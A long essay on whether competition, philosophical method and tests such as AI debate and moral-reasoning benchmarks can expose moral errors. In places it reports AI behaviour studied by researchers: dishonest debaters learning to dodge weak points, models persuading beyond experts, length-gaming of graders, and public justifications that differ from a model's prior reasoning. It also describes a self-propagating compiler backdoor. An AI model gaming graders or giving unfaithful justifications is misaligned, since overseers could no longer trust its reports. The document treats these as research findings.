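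The sociologists Rodney Stark and William Bainbridge offered another explanation in 1996 for why religious communes outlasted secular ones. Members of a secular commune expected a better life on earth, and after a couple of winters they could tell whether they had it. Members of a religious commune expected their main reward after death, so a bad harvest didn't show them that they had chosen badly. If this is right, some communes lasted because their members couldn't find out whether the central promise was false, and their long survival is poor evidence that their beliefs were true.

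Survival is also an odd measure of success. In an earlier study of communes, Rosabeth Moss Kanter counted a commune as successful if it survived for 25 years. Her critics objected that this measure ignores why people joined and whether they got what they came for.

The Shakers, a Christian sect whose founder brought it from England to America in 1774, outlasted almost every other commune. They had several thousand members in the mid-nineteenth century. Because they were celibate, they depended on converts and on the orphans they took in. Both became scarce, and by the 2020s only two or three Shakers remained, in Maine. Their decline shows that a celibate group needs a steady supply of recruits, but the Shakers already knew that. They also let women lead alongside men and refused to fight in wars. Anyone who thinks their decline refutes celibacy would have to explain why it doesn't refute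 those norms too.

### When the worse norm wins

Rome conquered the Mediterranean while enslaving a large share of the people it defeated, and the Mongols built the largest land empire in history by conquest. Competition can even reward a norm because it is cruel. Some historians argue that in West Africa during the Atlantic slave trade, rulers who sold captives could buy guns, and rulers who refused risked defeat by neighbours with guns. Where that was true, slave raiding would have spread from state to state even if most people in the region hated it.

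In the earlier arithmetic, the planter gave no weight to the welfare of the people he enslaved. Competition between societies can produce much the same result without anybody choosing the weights, because suffering affects who wins only if it weakens a society, for instance through revolts, escapes or lost work. The suffering of people whom guards can easily control hardly affects the outcome, and the suffering of a caged hen affects it even less.

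Cruelty sometimes weakens a society. During the American Civil War, many enslaved people fled to Union lines, and about 180,000 Black soldiers, many of whom had escaped from slavery, fought for the Union. But the Union also had more than twice the Confederacy's population and most of the country's factories. If the South had had the factories, slavery might have lasted much longer, and it would have been just as wrong.

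### Harmful customs that survive

In *Sick Societies* (1992), the anthropologist Robert Edgerton doubted that competition removes even the customs that do nobody any good. Kirkus Reviews describes the book as a catalogue of customs that damage people's well-being, including food taboos that lead to poor diets and religious beliefs that keep people afraid. According to *Robert Edgerton's 'Sick Societies' (1992) Revisited* (2017), a blog post that quotes him at length, Edgerton complained that scholars commonly assume human customs are adaptive, though nobody has shown that even most of them are. He also pointed out that every known population agrees that a steel axe is better than a stone one. People can test the axes in an afternoon by chopping down two trees, but they have no comparable test for customs.

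One reason harmful customs can survive is that some societies have no competitors. Rising seas cut Tasmania off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago, and when Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians had the simplest technology of any known society of the time, according to Henrich (2004). He argues that a small population gradually loses difficult skills because learners usually end up slightly less skilled than their teachers, and a small group is less likely to include someone who ends up better. Other researchers dispute this, but whatever the explanation, the Tasmanians had no neighbours to copy or compete with.

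Other societies make up for the damage their norms cause by harming outsiders. Among the Marind-anim of southern New Guinea, many men had sex with a bride in a ritual meant to promote fertility. The ritual probably spread infections that left many women unable to have children. The Marind-anim kept up their numbers partly by capturing children in raids on distant peoples and raising them as their own.

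A custom can also persist because anyone who gives it up alone is worse off. Chinese families bound their daughters' feet for roughly a thousand years, during much of which China was among the richest societies in the world. Gerry Mackie argued in 1996 that a family that stopped alone would have been unable to find husbands for its daughters. In the 1890s, reformers got families to pledge together that they would neither bind their daughters' feet nor let their sons marry women with bound feet. In one rural county south of Beijing, the prevalence of foot-binding fell from 94 percent in 1899 to almost nothing in 1919. Competition between societies played some part, because reformers argued that foot-binding weakened the nation, and China's defeat by Japan in 1895 made people more willing to listen. By then the practice had lasted about a thousand years despite the pain it caused girls.

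In *Human Cultures Are Primarily Adaptive at the Group Level*, Wilson takes the opposite view from Edgerton. He accepts that some traits are by-products, or leftovers from a different environment, and thinks researchers should examine each one separately. The two may disagree less than it seems, because Edgerton was asking whether customs harm people, while Wilson asks whether they help groups function. A terrifying initiation could do both, if it traumatises boys and turns them into loyal warriors. Wilson's view therefore gives no more reason than Edgerton's to expect competition to expose moral errors.

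### The case for open institutions

A more hopeful argument is that societies do better when they treat people well. People work harder when nobody can seize what they earn, fight harder for a government they think legitimate, and report problems when it is safe to do so. Over the long run, open and less coercive institutions should therefore outcompete the others because they serve people better.

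There is some evidence that a society's political institutions affect its wealth and its success in war. Daron Acemoglu and colleagues estimated in 2019 that a country that becomes democratic is about 20 percent richer per person after 25 years than it would otherwise have been. Dan Reiter and Allan Stam (2002) found that since 1816 democracies won 93 percent of the wars they started, compared with 60 percent for dictatorships. They think elected leaders choose their wars more carefully because voters punish them for losing. Alexander Downes replied in 2009 that the advantage is no longer statistically significant once draws count as outcomes and countries that joined a war later are treated separately.

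The strongest evidence comes from people who move. About three million people left East Germany for the West before the government built the Berlin Wall in 1961, and very few went the other way. In an experiment that Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach published in 2006, players repeatedly chose between two groups and then decided how much to pay into a common fund. In one group, members could pay to fine or reward each other. Only about a third of players chose that group at first, but nearly all had joined it by the end, and almost everyone there was contributing. The fines made it more coercive than the other group, but its members evidently thought they were better off there.

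Migration is a better test than war of how people fare under a society's norms, because those people make the comparison themselves. It still leaves out anyone who can't leave. East German border guards, for example, shot people who tried to. People also move for wages, so a rich society can attract migrants while treating some of its members terribly.

The evidence also depends on when someone looks. Samuel Huntington counted 29 democracies in the early 1920s and only 12 in 1942. An observer in 1942 who judged institutions by their success in competition would have had good reason to favour dictatorship. Defenders of open institutions can fairly reply that 20 years is too short a test, but then the last 80 years may be too short as well.

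### Hanson on cultural drift

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, thinks competition between societies does much less to select norms than it used to. According to *Our Big Oops*, hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures merged into a few hundred national cultures, and then into a single dominant culture shared by the world's elites. Because of health, wealth and peace, cultures now hardly ever die. Activists keep changing norms for reasons largely unrelated to whether the new norms help a society survive, and the world economy doubles in less than twenty years. Hanson calls the result cultural drift. According to *Trying to understand Hanson’s Cultural Drift argument*, a summary of a talk he gave in 2024, the argument comes from biology, where Hanson thinks selection between species matters more than selection within them.

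The number of cultures matters even if selection itself stays equally strong, because with few competitors luck decides more of the outcomes. Suppose that half of N cultures have a norm with advantage s. In a standard model from population genetics, the chance that it eventually takes over, rather than dying out by bad luck, is

1 / (1 + e^(−Ns))

When the better norm's selective advantage, s, is 0.05, it wins 99 percent of the time among 100 cultures, 73 percent among 20, and 56 percent among five, which is little better than chance. With only one culture, no comparison is possible.

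Hanson's premise about uniformity is open to question. Elites in Shanghai, Riyadh and San Francisco may wear similar clothes and use similar phones, but they disagree about religion, free speech and the position of women. Easier travel and communication also help people learn how others live, so imitation could have sped up while conquest slowed down. And much of the selection that has weakened came through war and famine. Someone who thinks those forces mainly rewarded conquerors could accept Hanson's whole account of drift and still welcome the weaker selection.

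He sees differences in birth rates as the main remaining selection pressure. The Amish, a traditional Christian group with large families, number about 400,000 in North America, and their population doubles roughly every twenty years. If that continued, it would equal the current US population in a little under two centuries. The Amish usually end their children's schooling at about fourteen. A world full of their descendants would probably regard this as obviously right, and the Shakers left no descendants who could disagree.

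## Errors about how to do philosophy

Someone who wonders whether the Amish are right to end their children's schooling at fourteen could think about particular children and trust her reactions, or start from a general principle about what parents owe their children. If she chooses a bad method, her mistake is metaphilosophical, and it may be harder to notice than a mistake about schooling.

People look for their philosophical mistakes using their own method, which determines what they count as evidence, which cases they treat as counterexamples, and when they think they have answered an objection. Someone with a sound method has some chance of discovering a false belief, but someone with a faulty method will use that same method to examine any doubts about it, like a shopkeeper who tests his scales with weights he measured on them.

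### Cases against principles

Suppose Nadia trusts her judgments about particular cases and Owen trusts simple principles. They discuss a sheriff facing a mob that will kill five people unless somebody hangs for a murder. The murderer has escaped, but the sheriff could frame a homeless man, and nobody would find out. Nadia is certain that this would be wrong, so she rejects the principle that we should always save the most lives. Owen keeps the principle. He thinks we recoil because framing people nearly always does more harm than good, and that this feeling misleads us in an invented case where framing someone doesn't.

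If they have had ten disagreements like this, each can go through the record and conclude that they were right and the other was wrong all ten times. Each can also explain the other's mistakes. Owen can cite Peter Singer's 1974 suggestion that our reactions to cases may be left over from discarded religions and from customs that once helped groups survive. Nadia can answer that Owen likes simple theories because they work in physics, and that nobody has shown morality to be simple.

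Owen and Nadia could test their methods on questions they now agree about. Around 1785 Jeremy Bentham argued from principle that the laws against sex between men were unjustified, though most people around him found such acts disgusting. In 1797 Immanuel Kant argued from principle that it would be wrong to lie to a murderer who asks where your friend is hiding. Owen will say that Kant had the wrong principle, and Nadia will say that he should have trusted his reaction to the case. The test gives them some evidence, but they can't use it to decide who is right about the sheriff unless a method that did well on the agreed questions also does well on the disputed ones.

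### Lewis on methods that recommend themselves

Philosophers can study this problem more exactly for inductive methods, which are systematic ways of basing our confidence in beliefs on evidence. In *Immodest Inductive Methods*, David Lewis (1971) points out that we want the most accurate method but need a method to estimate accuracy. He compares this to consumer magazines that rank each other. A reader who consults one to find out which is best must already trust it.

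Lewis says that one method recommends another if, by the first method's estimates, no rival is more accurate than the second. A method that recommends itself is "immodest", which is easy to achieve. Lewis borrows the example of a fortune-teller who knows her crystal ball is reliable because she looked into it to find out. But a method that doesn't recommend itself has a serious fault, since anyone who trusts it should switch to another. Lewis concludes that immodesty is necessary for a good method but not sufficient.

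He then asked how many methods in one family would pass. Rudolf Carnap had studied methods that differ only in a number, λ, which measures how cautiously they learn. Suppose you have seen s things, sᵢ of them of kind i, and there are k kinds. The probability that the next thing is of kind i is

(sᵢ + λ/k) / (s + λ)

This amounts to adding λ imaginary observations, spread evenly over the kinds. Say you draw one marble from a bag and it is red. If the only kinds are red and not red, the chance that the next marble is red is 55 percent with λ = 10, 67 percent with λ = 2, and 100 percent with λ = 0.

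Using a measure of accuracy taken from Carnap, Lewis proved that exactly one value of λ is immodest for any given sample. This is an unsatisfying solution because that value is 0 when the sample is empty or all of one kind. After drawing a single red marble, you would have to be certain that the next one is red.

Lewis thought this was plainly unreasonable. He kept the requirement of immodesty and preferred to reject the measure of accuracy, which Carnap had not argued for. Rather like Nadia, he gave up a plausible general assumption because of a firm judgment about a case. Owen might complain that Lewis rejected the measure because he disliked the result.

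Stephen Spielman's reply, *Lewis on Immodest Inductive Models* (1972), proposed that estimates of accuracy should ignore circumstances that the evidence rules out, as Lewis reports in *Spielman and Lewis on Inductive Immodesty* (1974). With that change, every method in the family recommends itself on any evidence. So self-approval either selected a method that was sometimes absurd or excluded no method, depending on how Lewis and Spielman measured accuracy.

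A simpler calculation shows why self-approval comes so easily. Suppose Nadia is 90 percent confident that framing the man is wrong, and Owen is 20 percent confident. Measure a person's error by the squared distance between their confidence and the truth, which is 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it isn't. Someone with confidence p expects a person with confidence q to have an error of

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

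The expected error is smallest when q = p, so everyone expects their own confidence to do best. Nadia expects an error of 0.09 from herself and 0.58 from Owen. Owen expects 0.16 from himself and 0.65 from Nadia.

In *How to disagree about how to disagree* (2010), Adam Elga imagines a reader complaining that *Consumer Reports* always rates itself the best consumer magazine. The editors can fairly answer that they couldn't consistently recommend one toaster while saying that a magazine recommending a different one gives better advice. This clears them of vanity, but their rating still gives readers no reason to trust them.

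### Methods that fail their own test

Sometimes a method does recommend against itself, and then people can find the fault in it without outside help. Elga's main example is the conciliatory view of disagreement, on which you should move towards the opinion of a trusted adviser who has the same evidence and disagrees with you. If the adviser rejects the conciliatory view, then on that view you should become less confident in the view itself. Elga concludes that such views give incoherent advice and can't be right. He thinks a restricted version survives, on which people should move towards an adviser's opinion about many things but not about disagreement itself.

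The reasoning behind taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem has a similar difficulty. Suppose the predictor will examine a woman tonight and offer her the boxes tomorrow, and a pill would turn her into someone who takes only the closed box. By her own reasoning she should swallow it, because that would cause the predictor to put in the million dollars, leaving her about $999,000 better off. So her way of making decisions implies that she should replace it, at least for tonight.

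Lewis favoured taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. In 1981 he explained that people who do so don't end up rich because the predictor rewards irrationality. On that view, someone who takes both boxes has a reason to make herself irrational but no reason to think her theory is false. Wei Dai, in a comment under his post *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (2023), cites the popularity of taking both boxes as a sign that people often fail to recognise good philosophy. Someone who takes both boxes could cite Dai's comment as a sign of the same failure.

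### Dai on philosophy as an unfinished process

In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019), Dai describes philosophy as what people do with questions they have no established method for answering. It may be able to solve any kind of problem, but it is painfully slow, so he thinks it makes sense to use it to find faster methods, as people did when they worked out how to do science. To find a faster method for philosophy itself, they would have to understand what good philosophical reasoning consists of.

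He compares philosophy to a General Turing Machine, a theoretical computer described by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. An ordinary Turing machine solves a problem by writing an answer and stopping. A general one can run forever and revise its answer. It solves the problem if it eventually stops making changes and its final answer is right.

Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, is an example. A program could display "true", check the even numbers one at a time, and switch to "false" if it found an exception. The program will end up displaying the correct answer whether or not the conjecture is true. But if it is true, nobody will ever be able to tell from the screen that the answer is final. Programmers have checked every even number up to four quintillion without finding an exception, and mathematicians still don't know whether the conjecture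 is true.

Philosophers also keep changing their minds as new arguments appear. Dai thinks they might settle on the right answer without ever knowing it. Unlike a mathematical dispute, which a proof can end, a philosophical dispute may stay open after any number of rounds of argument. The comparison is too favorable to philosophy, because we can tell from the Goldbach program's instructions that it will end up with the right answer, whereas nobody has shown that philosophical argument eventually leads to the truth.

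Dai considers whether machine learning could copy the process, and divides philosophical reasoning into three parts:

1. Proposing new ideas, arguments and counterarguments.
2. Evaluating the ones that people have already proposed.
3. Updating a hidden state, in response to past arguments, that changes how the person does the first two.

For example, a philosopher who writes about punishment might read a prisoner's memoir, then think of different arguments and find different ones convincing. Her published papers would record the arguments but not what changed in her.

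Dai thinks a machine might learn the second part fairly easily, and developers would be tempted to search for whatever arguments the trained evaluator rates highest. That would leave out the other two parts, which he thinks are very hard or impossible to capture with machine learning because there are too few examples of people having good new ideas and nobody can observe the hidden state. He sees no grounds for confidence that leaving these parts out would be safe unless we understand philosophy better. Developers also couldn't tell whether a copy was good enough, since they don't know how the original works.

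How often a highly rated argument is sound depends on the source of the arguments as well as on the evaluator. Suppose an evaluator gives top marks to 90 percent of sound arguments and 1 percent of unsound ones. If one in ten of the arguments it receives is sound, about 91 percent of those with top marks are sound. If a search program supplies arguments of which only one in a thousand is sound, the figure falls to about 8 percent, although the evaluator is no less accurate.

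Language models can now produce many philosophical arguments, so a lack of examples is a weaker reason for doubt than it was in 2019. But nobody knows what share of those arguments are sound, and the hidden state still can't be observed.

### Checking a method from outside

A reader replied to Dai that we couldn't know when we had found the right account of philosophy anyway. The reader suggested building better and better models of philosophical reasoning and comparing them with each other and with human reasoning set aside for this. If the models kept agreeing as they improved, we could trust them more. They wouldn't have to give the same answer, only answers that the other models rated acceptable and not disastrous.

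Dai answered that the models could all fail on some class of problems nobody has thought of yet, and that such an error would be easy to miss because nobody would know to test for it. He would rather come to understand philosophy as well as we understand mathematics, or let a group of excellent thinkers work somewhere safe without time pressure. The group would still depend on its own methods. The reader's proposal would help expose errors that vary from model to model, but not errors they all share. Comparing models that learned from the same books could be a bit like Ludwig Wittgenstein's example of someone who buys several copies of the morning paper to make sure that what it says is true.

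In the discussion under *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy*, another participant argued that philosophers can improve their methods even if they have to use those methods to do it. They could apply a rough theory of how people ought to act to the practice of philosophy, then use the better philosophy to improve the theory. Programmers similarly use the old version of a compiler, a program that translates human-readable code into code a machine can run, to build the new version.

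In 1984 Ken Thompson, who had worked out the chess ending, showed how this can go wrong. A programmer can rig a compiler so that it secretly adds a flaw to every new compiler it builds. The flaw doesn't appear in the new compiler's readable code, so nobody will find it by reading that code. Someone else can detect it by also building the new compiler with an unrelated one and comparing the results, since a mismatch is a reason to inspect the machine code. Nadia and Owen already have a mismatch, but they have nothing like machine code to inspect.

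In *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom*, Thane Ruthenis tries to define philosophical success so that people could recognise failure. He thinks the core of philosophy is finding concepts that divide some part of the world into pieces people can study separately. Good concepts should work for nearly everything in their domain and support accurate predictions. Phlogiston, the substance early chemists thought burning released, fell short because it had to have positive weight in some materials and negative weight in metals, which get heavier when they burn. His definition suits questions that could become sciences. It helps less with the planter, because his concepts predicted his harvests well.

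### Whether there is a correct method to miss

There may be no right way to do philosophy. A reply to Dai's 2023 post suggests that people make up methods based on their assumptions and surroundings, and that there is no correct method, just as there are no correct preferences. If so, neither Nadia nor Owen has missed anything by choosing one method over the other. Dai says he has considered this possibility and wishes more people would study it.

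The writer of the reply still thinks some philosophy is better than the rest, because good philosophy should make people more capable. On this view, building a company might clear up more philosophical confusion than thinking alone, because founders keep finding out when they are wrong. Dai asked which philosophical questions anyone had ever settled that way. Practical results can expose factual errors, but many slave traders ran successful companies despite their moral errors.

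Another reader pointed out that if there is no correct method, people have more reason to decide which methods they endorse before they leave the work to AI systems, because a smarter system couldn't discover the right method for them.

Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, takes a similar position in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026). He thinks philosophers often try to extend familiar concepts to unfamiliar cases, such as when they ask whether we may use pigs in medical experiments. There may be no single correct way to do this, but we might still care that it is done our way. He therefore wants AI systems to do "human-like" philosophy, the kind that humans would endorse on reflection, even if that standard is an accident of human psychology.

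A system would need both the ability to reason this way and the disposition to do it. Carlsmith worries more about the disposition, because a sufficiently advanced system would know how humans reason even if it didn't reason like them. In his main example, a system has to judge whether some way of influencing a person is manipulative. It can't always ask her, and it may foresee that she would answer yes or no depending on how it worded the question.

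Carlsmith doesn't think AI systems need perfect philosophy. People often get philosophical questions wrong and still get by, so he is most concerned about mistakes that would put us permanently on the wrong path. That seems sensible, though people might not know they had made such a mistake.

Carlsmith's standard also changes what counts as an error of method more than it changes our chances of noticing one. Under this standard, Nadia would be mistaken if she would give up her method on reflection. But she has to reflect in some way, and Carlsmith has argued that different ways of reflecting may lead to different conclusions. He accepts that different people might endorse different kinds of philosophy and doesn't try to settle whose should count. He also acknowledges that ethics never provides the kind of feedback that forecasting does, since a consensus doesn't show whether people are right.

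Someone must also decide what counts as "human-like" philosophy. Carlsmith says philosophers typically balance intuitions against principles. A commenter under *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* warned against making this balancing part of the definition, citing Singer's 1974 criticism of it. Developers who included it would be siding against Owen.

In the same comments, Dai objected that human philosophers disagree so much that many of their views and methods must be wrong. Developers would seemingly have to impose their own tradition on everyone else, reproduce the whole range of human traditions, or find some compromise, and he finds none of these acceptable. He also fears that AI systems could surpass humans at most things while remaining worse at philosophy, and that by then it would be too late to stop.

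Dai later saw one narrow way out, in which AI systems might realise they are bad at philosophy and understand what follows from that. He expects them to lack this insight by default, though he thinks it may be somewhat easier to give them than philosophical skill. In a 2026 Forethought podcast, Fin Moorhouse doubted that AI systems could evaluate their own reasoning as well as they would need to. Like Nadia and Owen, a system that judges its philosophy by its own standards will usually conclude that it is doing well.

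## Substitute tests for moral and philosophical claims

When people can't check a claim directly, they can check something that tends to accompany truth, such as whether the argument for the claim is valid or whether independent judges accept it. Such a substitute test is useful only if true claims pass it more often than false ones, and still do when people are trying to make their claims pass. Mathematicians seldom need substitute tests because they can check the proof.

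### How errors surface in mathematics

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts produced by an unreleased AI model, announcing them in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. OpenAI had said on 21 September, in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, that it began training the model on 28 August and that the model had already resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems. OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems, and the manuscripts fall into 372 families of related results, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

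Some errors were found within a day. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that on 7 October OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof and revised fourteen others. About 42 percent of the main results also had a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Lean can't show that a result is new or important, and somebody still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the claim in the manuscript. Mathematicians had not yet assessed most of the collection.

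Mathematicians can check OpenAI's proofs without trusting OpenAI. According to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland said that people should treat claims about a single agent solving problems in one attempt as unverified until others can use the model. His doubt concerns how OpenAI got the proofs, which doesn't affect whether they are valid.

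During training, developers can also reward a model for proofs that pass a check and discard the attempts that fail. They have no comparable way to decide which of the model's answers to moral questions to discard.

### Formal proofs in ethics

Some moral arguments do have proofs. In 1970 Amartya Sen proved that two attractive principles conflict, using the example of a single copy of a novel that some people find indecent. A prudish man would most like nobody to read it, but he would rather read it himself than let his neighbour enjoy it. The neighbour would most like the prude to read it, would next prefer to read it himself, and would least like it to go unread. The proof has three steps:

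1. Whether the prude reads the book or nobody does is the prude's own business, so it is better that nobody reads it than that he does.
2. Whether the neighbour reads it or nobody does is the neighbour's business, so it is better that the neighbour reads it than that nobody does.
3. Both men would rather the prude read it than the neighbour, so that is better too.

"The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal" (Sen, 1970) describes a prude and his neighbour who disagree about who should read a book. The prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than have his neighbour read it. The neighbour would most like the prude to read it, but would rather read it himself than have nobody read it. If people should decide private matters for themselves, nobody reading it is better than the prude reading it, and the neighbour reading it is better than nobody reading it. If whatever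 everyone prefers is better, the prude reading it is better than the neighbour reading it. These rankings form a circle, so the two principles can't both be true if "better" can't go in a circle. Sen's proof shows that anyone who believed all of this was mistaken, as surely as checking a calculation reveals a sign error, but like other inconsistencies, it doesn't show which belief to give up.

The economist John Harsanyi proved a more constructive result in 1955. Suppose that everyone's preferences, and those of an impartial planner, meet the standard conditions for rational choice under risk, and that the planner is indifferent between two options whenever everybody else is. Then the planner must rank options by a weighted sum, Σ wᵢuᵢ, the formula the slave owner used in the earlier arithmetic. The theorem does not determine the weights. If the planner must also prefer whatever is better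 for someone and worse for no one, every weight must be positive, but the slave owner could still give the people he enslaved tiny weights or leave them out of the sum, and a computer checking his proof would find no error.

People can also hide a disputed claim in a definition. Anyone can validly prove that lying is always wrong by defining a lie as a false statement that it is wrong to make. An AI system that searched for moral proofs could produce thousands that Lean would accept, but philosophers would still have to check the premises and definitions by hand.

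### Debate between AI systems

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question in front of a human judge. The judge might not know the answer, but each debater would have a reason to point out the other's mistakes. They hoped that a lie would be harder to defend than to expose, so the side that convinced the judge would usually be right.

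There is some evidence, from questions whose answers researchers already know, that debate helps judges find the right answer. In a 2024 experiment by Akbir Khan and colleagues, AI debaters argued over questions about stories that they could read but the judges couldn't. Human judges chose the right answer 88 percent of the time after a debate, compared with 60 percent when they had only the question. The debaters could quote from the story, and the judges could see which quotations were genuine.

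Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026) point out in *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* that researchers need a known answer to test whether debate works. The successful experiments covered tasks such as reading, mathematics and coding, where the researchers could assign one debater the wrong answer. That debater tends to be less persuasive and quicker to concede. In a moral dispute, such as whether a sheriff may frame an innocent man, the debaters have no story to quote from, and researchers don't know in advance which debater is right, so they can't measure how often the right one wins.

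Debaters can also win by being persuasive. Henselmans and colleagues cite research in which AI systems persuaded people more effectively than expert human debaters who had prepared and had an incentive to win. They also cite earlier work in which dishonest debaters learned to avoid the weak parts of their case. A debate about the sheriff could still expose factual mistakes, such as a false claim about how mobs behave, or a premise one side had slipped in.

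### Grading the reasoning

Other researchers grade the reasoning instead of the verdict. For *MoReBench*, Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 moral dilemmas, such as whether to eat an unappealing meal that a friend cooked to show they care. They recruited 53 people with expertise in moral philosophy, who wrote 23,018 criteria for good answers and weighted each from −3 (critically detrimental) to +3 (critically important). The criteria include whether an answer identifies the relevant considerations and explains how they bear on each other. An AI model, GPT-oss-120b, then judges which criteria each answer meets. In its worst category, it scored 76 out of 100 against human graders on a standard measure of accuracy.

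To check that the criteria favoured neither side of a dilemma, the researchers had experts write strong essays for opposite conclusions in 30 cases. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the essays for one set of conclusions averaged 0.53 and those for the opposite set averaged 0.55. The difference could easily be chance, which is good evidence that the criteria are fair to both sides. But if one of the two conclusions in each case is wrong, half of these essays defend a wrong conclusion and still score as well as the others. The criteria can measure how thoroughly somebody reasons, but they are little help in judging whether the conclusion is true.

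A model can also easily fake thoroughness by writing more. In several model families, smaller models outscored the largest. Chiu and colleagues suggest that this was because small models spell out more steps, each of which may meet a criterion. They made a harder version of the test that multiplies a model's average score by 1,000 and divides it by the average length of its answers in characters. On this version, the largest model came first in four of the five families. However, a model can now raise its score by writing less, even if its answers earn fewer points. A model that averages 80 points in 4,000 characters gets 20, while one that averages 40 points in 1,000 characters gets 40.

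Chiu and colleagues concluded that leading large language models (LLMs) still reasoned poorly about such cases. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (June 2026), Zhu and Lazar attribute this result mostly to the test. The philosophers had written lists of criteria, while the models had written essays, so Zhu and Lazar gave the models the philosophers' task for 100 of the dilemmas. Claude Opus 4.6's lists captured 89.0 percent of the content of the human lists, GPT-5.4's 88.0 percent and Gemini 2.5 Pro's 83.6 percent. Their essays had scored 70.9, 68.2 and 71.9 on the same cases.

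This shows that the models know more relevant considerations than they put into one essay. But Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller and older model, captured 86.2 percent, more than Gemini 2.5 Pro, although its essays scored only 53.5. The test therefore probably measures something fairly easy, such as listing the considerations that come up in most dilemmas.

Zhu and Lazar also compared what the models and the philosophers had each left out. They chose the 100 dilemmas where the philosophers seemed to have the most points of their own, and still counted 5,748 points that only the models made and 2,542 that only the philosophers made. About 45 percent of the models' extra points concerned practical wisdom or framing, such as suggesting practical steps or presenting the dilemma in a balanced way. The two sides were about even on consequences, harm and benefit. Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that some people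 would not count advice about how to reason as a moral consideration.

Their most striking result came from rewriting the criteria. *MoReBench* had told its experts to write criteria that most good answers would meet, whatever their argument. GPT-5.4 checked 11,450 criteria against this rule and proposed replacements for those that broke it, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed the replacements. The two models changed 44 percent of the criteria. The table gives some of the scores that the same answers received before and after the changes.

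| Model | Original criteria | Rewritten criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.1 | 91.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.0 | 90.2 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B (small) | 72.4 | 89.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.2 | 89.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B (small) | 69.7 | 89.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 63.4 | 84.2 |
| Mean of all 13 models | 70.9 | 89.3 |

Zhu and Lazar conclude that the original criteria were too narrow and made the models look worse than they were. That is plausible, since some criteria bundled several demands together. But more general criteria are easier to meet, even for people who reason badly. Chiu and colleagues had also asked experts to write deliberately weak essays, and scores on the original criteria separated these from strong ones. Scoring the same essays with the rewritten criteria would show whether that is still true. Zhu and Lazar say that no human has done the essay task for comparison, so a score of 60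 could be better or worse than a person would get. They also say that criteria of this kind don't test whether a recommendation follows coherently from the reasoning.

An earlier test was designed to examine more closely how the steps of reasoning connect. In *Beyond Ethical Alignment*, Galatolo, Rappuoli and colleagues (2025) argue that a good moral assistant should first turn an abstract value, such as loyalty, into a rule for the situation at hand, then use that rule to judge the likely consequences of each option. They tested openly available models and found large differences between them. The persistent weakness was in abductive reasoning, which means finding the hypothesis that would best explain something. The test helps show which step in a chain of reasoning fails, but someone must first supply the list of values.

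### Cross-examining a model

Henselmans and colleagues tried to avoid a fixed list of considerations by asking models to defend their own answers. They gave nine models 200 dilemmas with no obvious answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then identified the kind of argument each model had used and asked it standard critical questions. For example, if a model had argued that a nurse should keep a secret because revealing it would do harm, the questions might be how likely that harm is and whether keeping the secret would also do harm. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored the replies on whether the claims were acceptable, relevant, and sufficient to support the conclusion.

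| Model | Average score (0 to 1) | Defences that failed on at least one point |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.89 | 1.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.83 | 11.3% |
| GLM 5.1 | 0.80 | 7.5% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 0.80 | 3.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.79 | 4.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.79 | 54.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.75 | 10.3% |
| Mistral Large 2512 | 0.74 | 12.8% |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.71 | 50.6% |

Two of the contestants were also judges. One came first, but the other had the highest failure rate, and GPT-5.4 failed Claude's defences for insufficient grounds about as often as Claude itself did, so simple favouritism doesn't explain the results.

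Low-scoring defences were about as long as high-scoring ones but contained more words like "might" and more expressions of self-doubt. Models contradicted themselves or abandoned their argument in only 2.1 percent of defences. More often they qualified a claim after a question about it. Henselmans and colleagues point out that this may be the right response to a good question, and that their scoring can't distinguish a wise concession from an evasive one. Training a model on these scores would probably teach it to concede less.

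The researchers also compared the reasoning a model produced before its verdict with the justification it gave afterward. The earlier reasoning held up slightly better under questioning. In at least one dilemma in five, every model they could compare used a different kind of argument in its public justification than in its earlier reasoning. Arguments from consequences were about twice as common in the public justifications. They couldn't compare GPT-5.4 because its reasoning is encrypted. Someone who grades only the public answer may therefore be grading an argument that played little part in the decision.

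If the planter defended his view calmly and consistently, whatever the questions, his score on this test would depend on the judge. A judge today would mark his premise unacceptable, but a judge who owned slaves might find it reasonable and give him a high score. The test can therefore catch contradictions and false statements of fact whoever the judge is, but it catches a false moral premise only when the judge already rejects it.

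### Graders that train their successors

AI models already do much of the grading in these studies. Bentham's Bulldog, whose essay argues that people can recognise better philosophy than they can produce, proposes a ladder built on that ability:

1. Human philosophers grade AI systems on their skill at philosophy, and developers modify the systems to do better.
2. This continues until the systems are somewhat better philosophers than the people grading them.
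3. Those systems grade the next generation, which grades the generation after it, and so on.

Graders would ignore whether they agree with a conclusion, unless it was so bizarre that the reasoning had to be flawed, such as that the Earth is flat. Developers could also build several ladders of systems and check whether the systems at the top agree.

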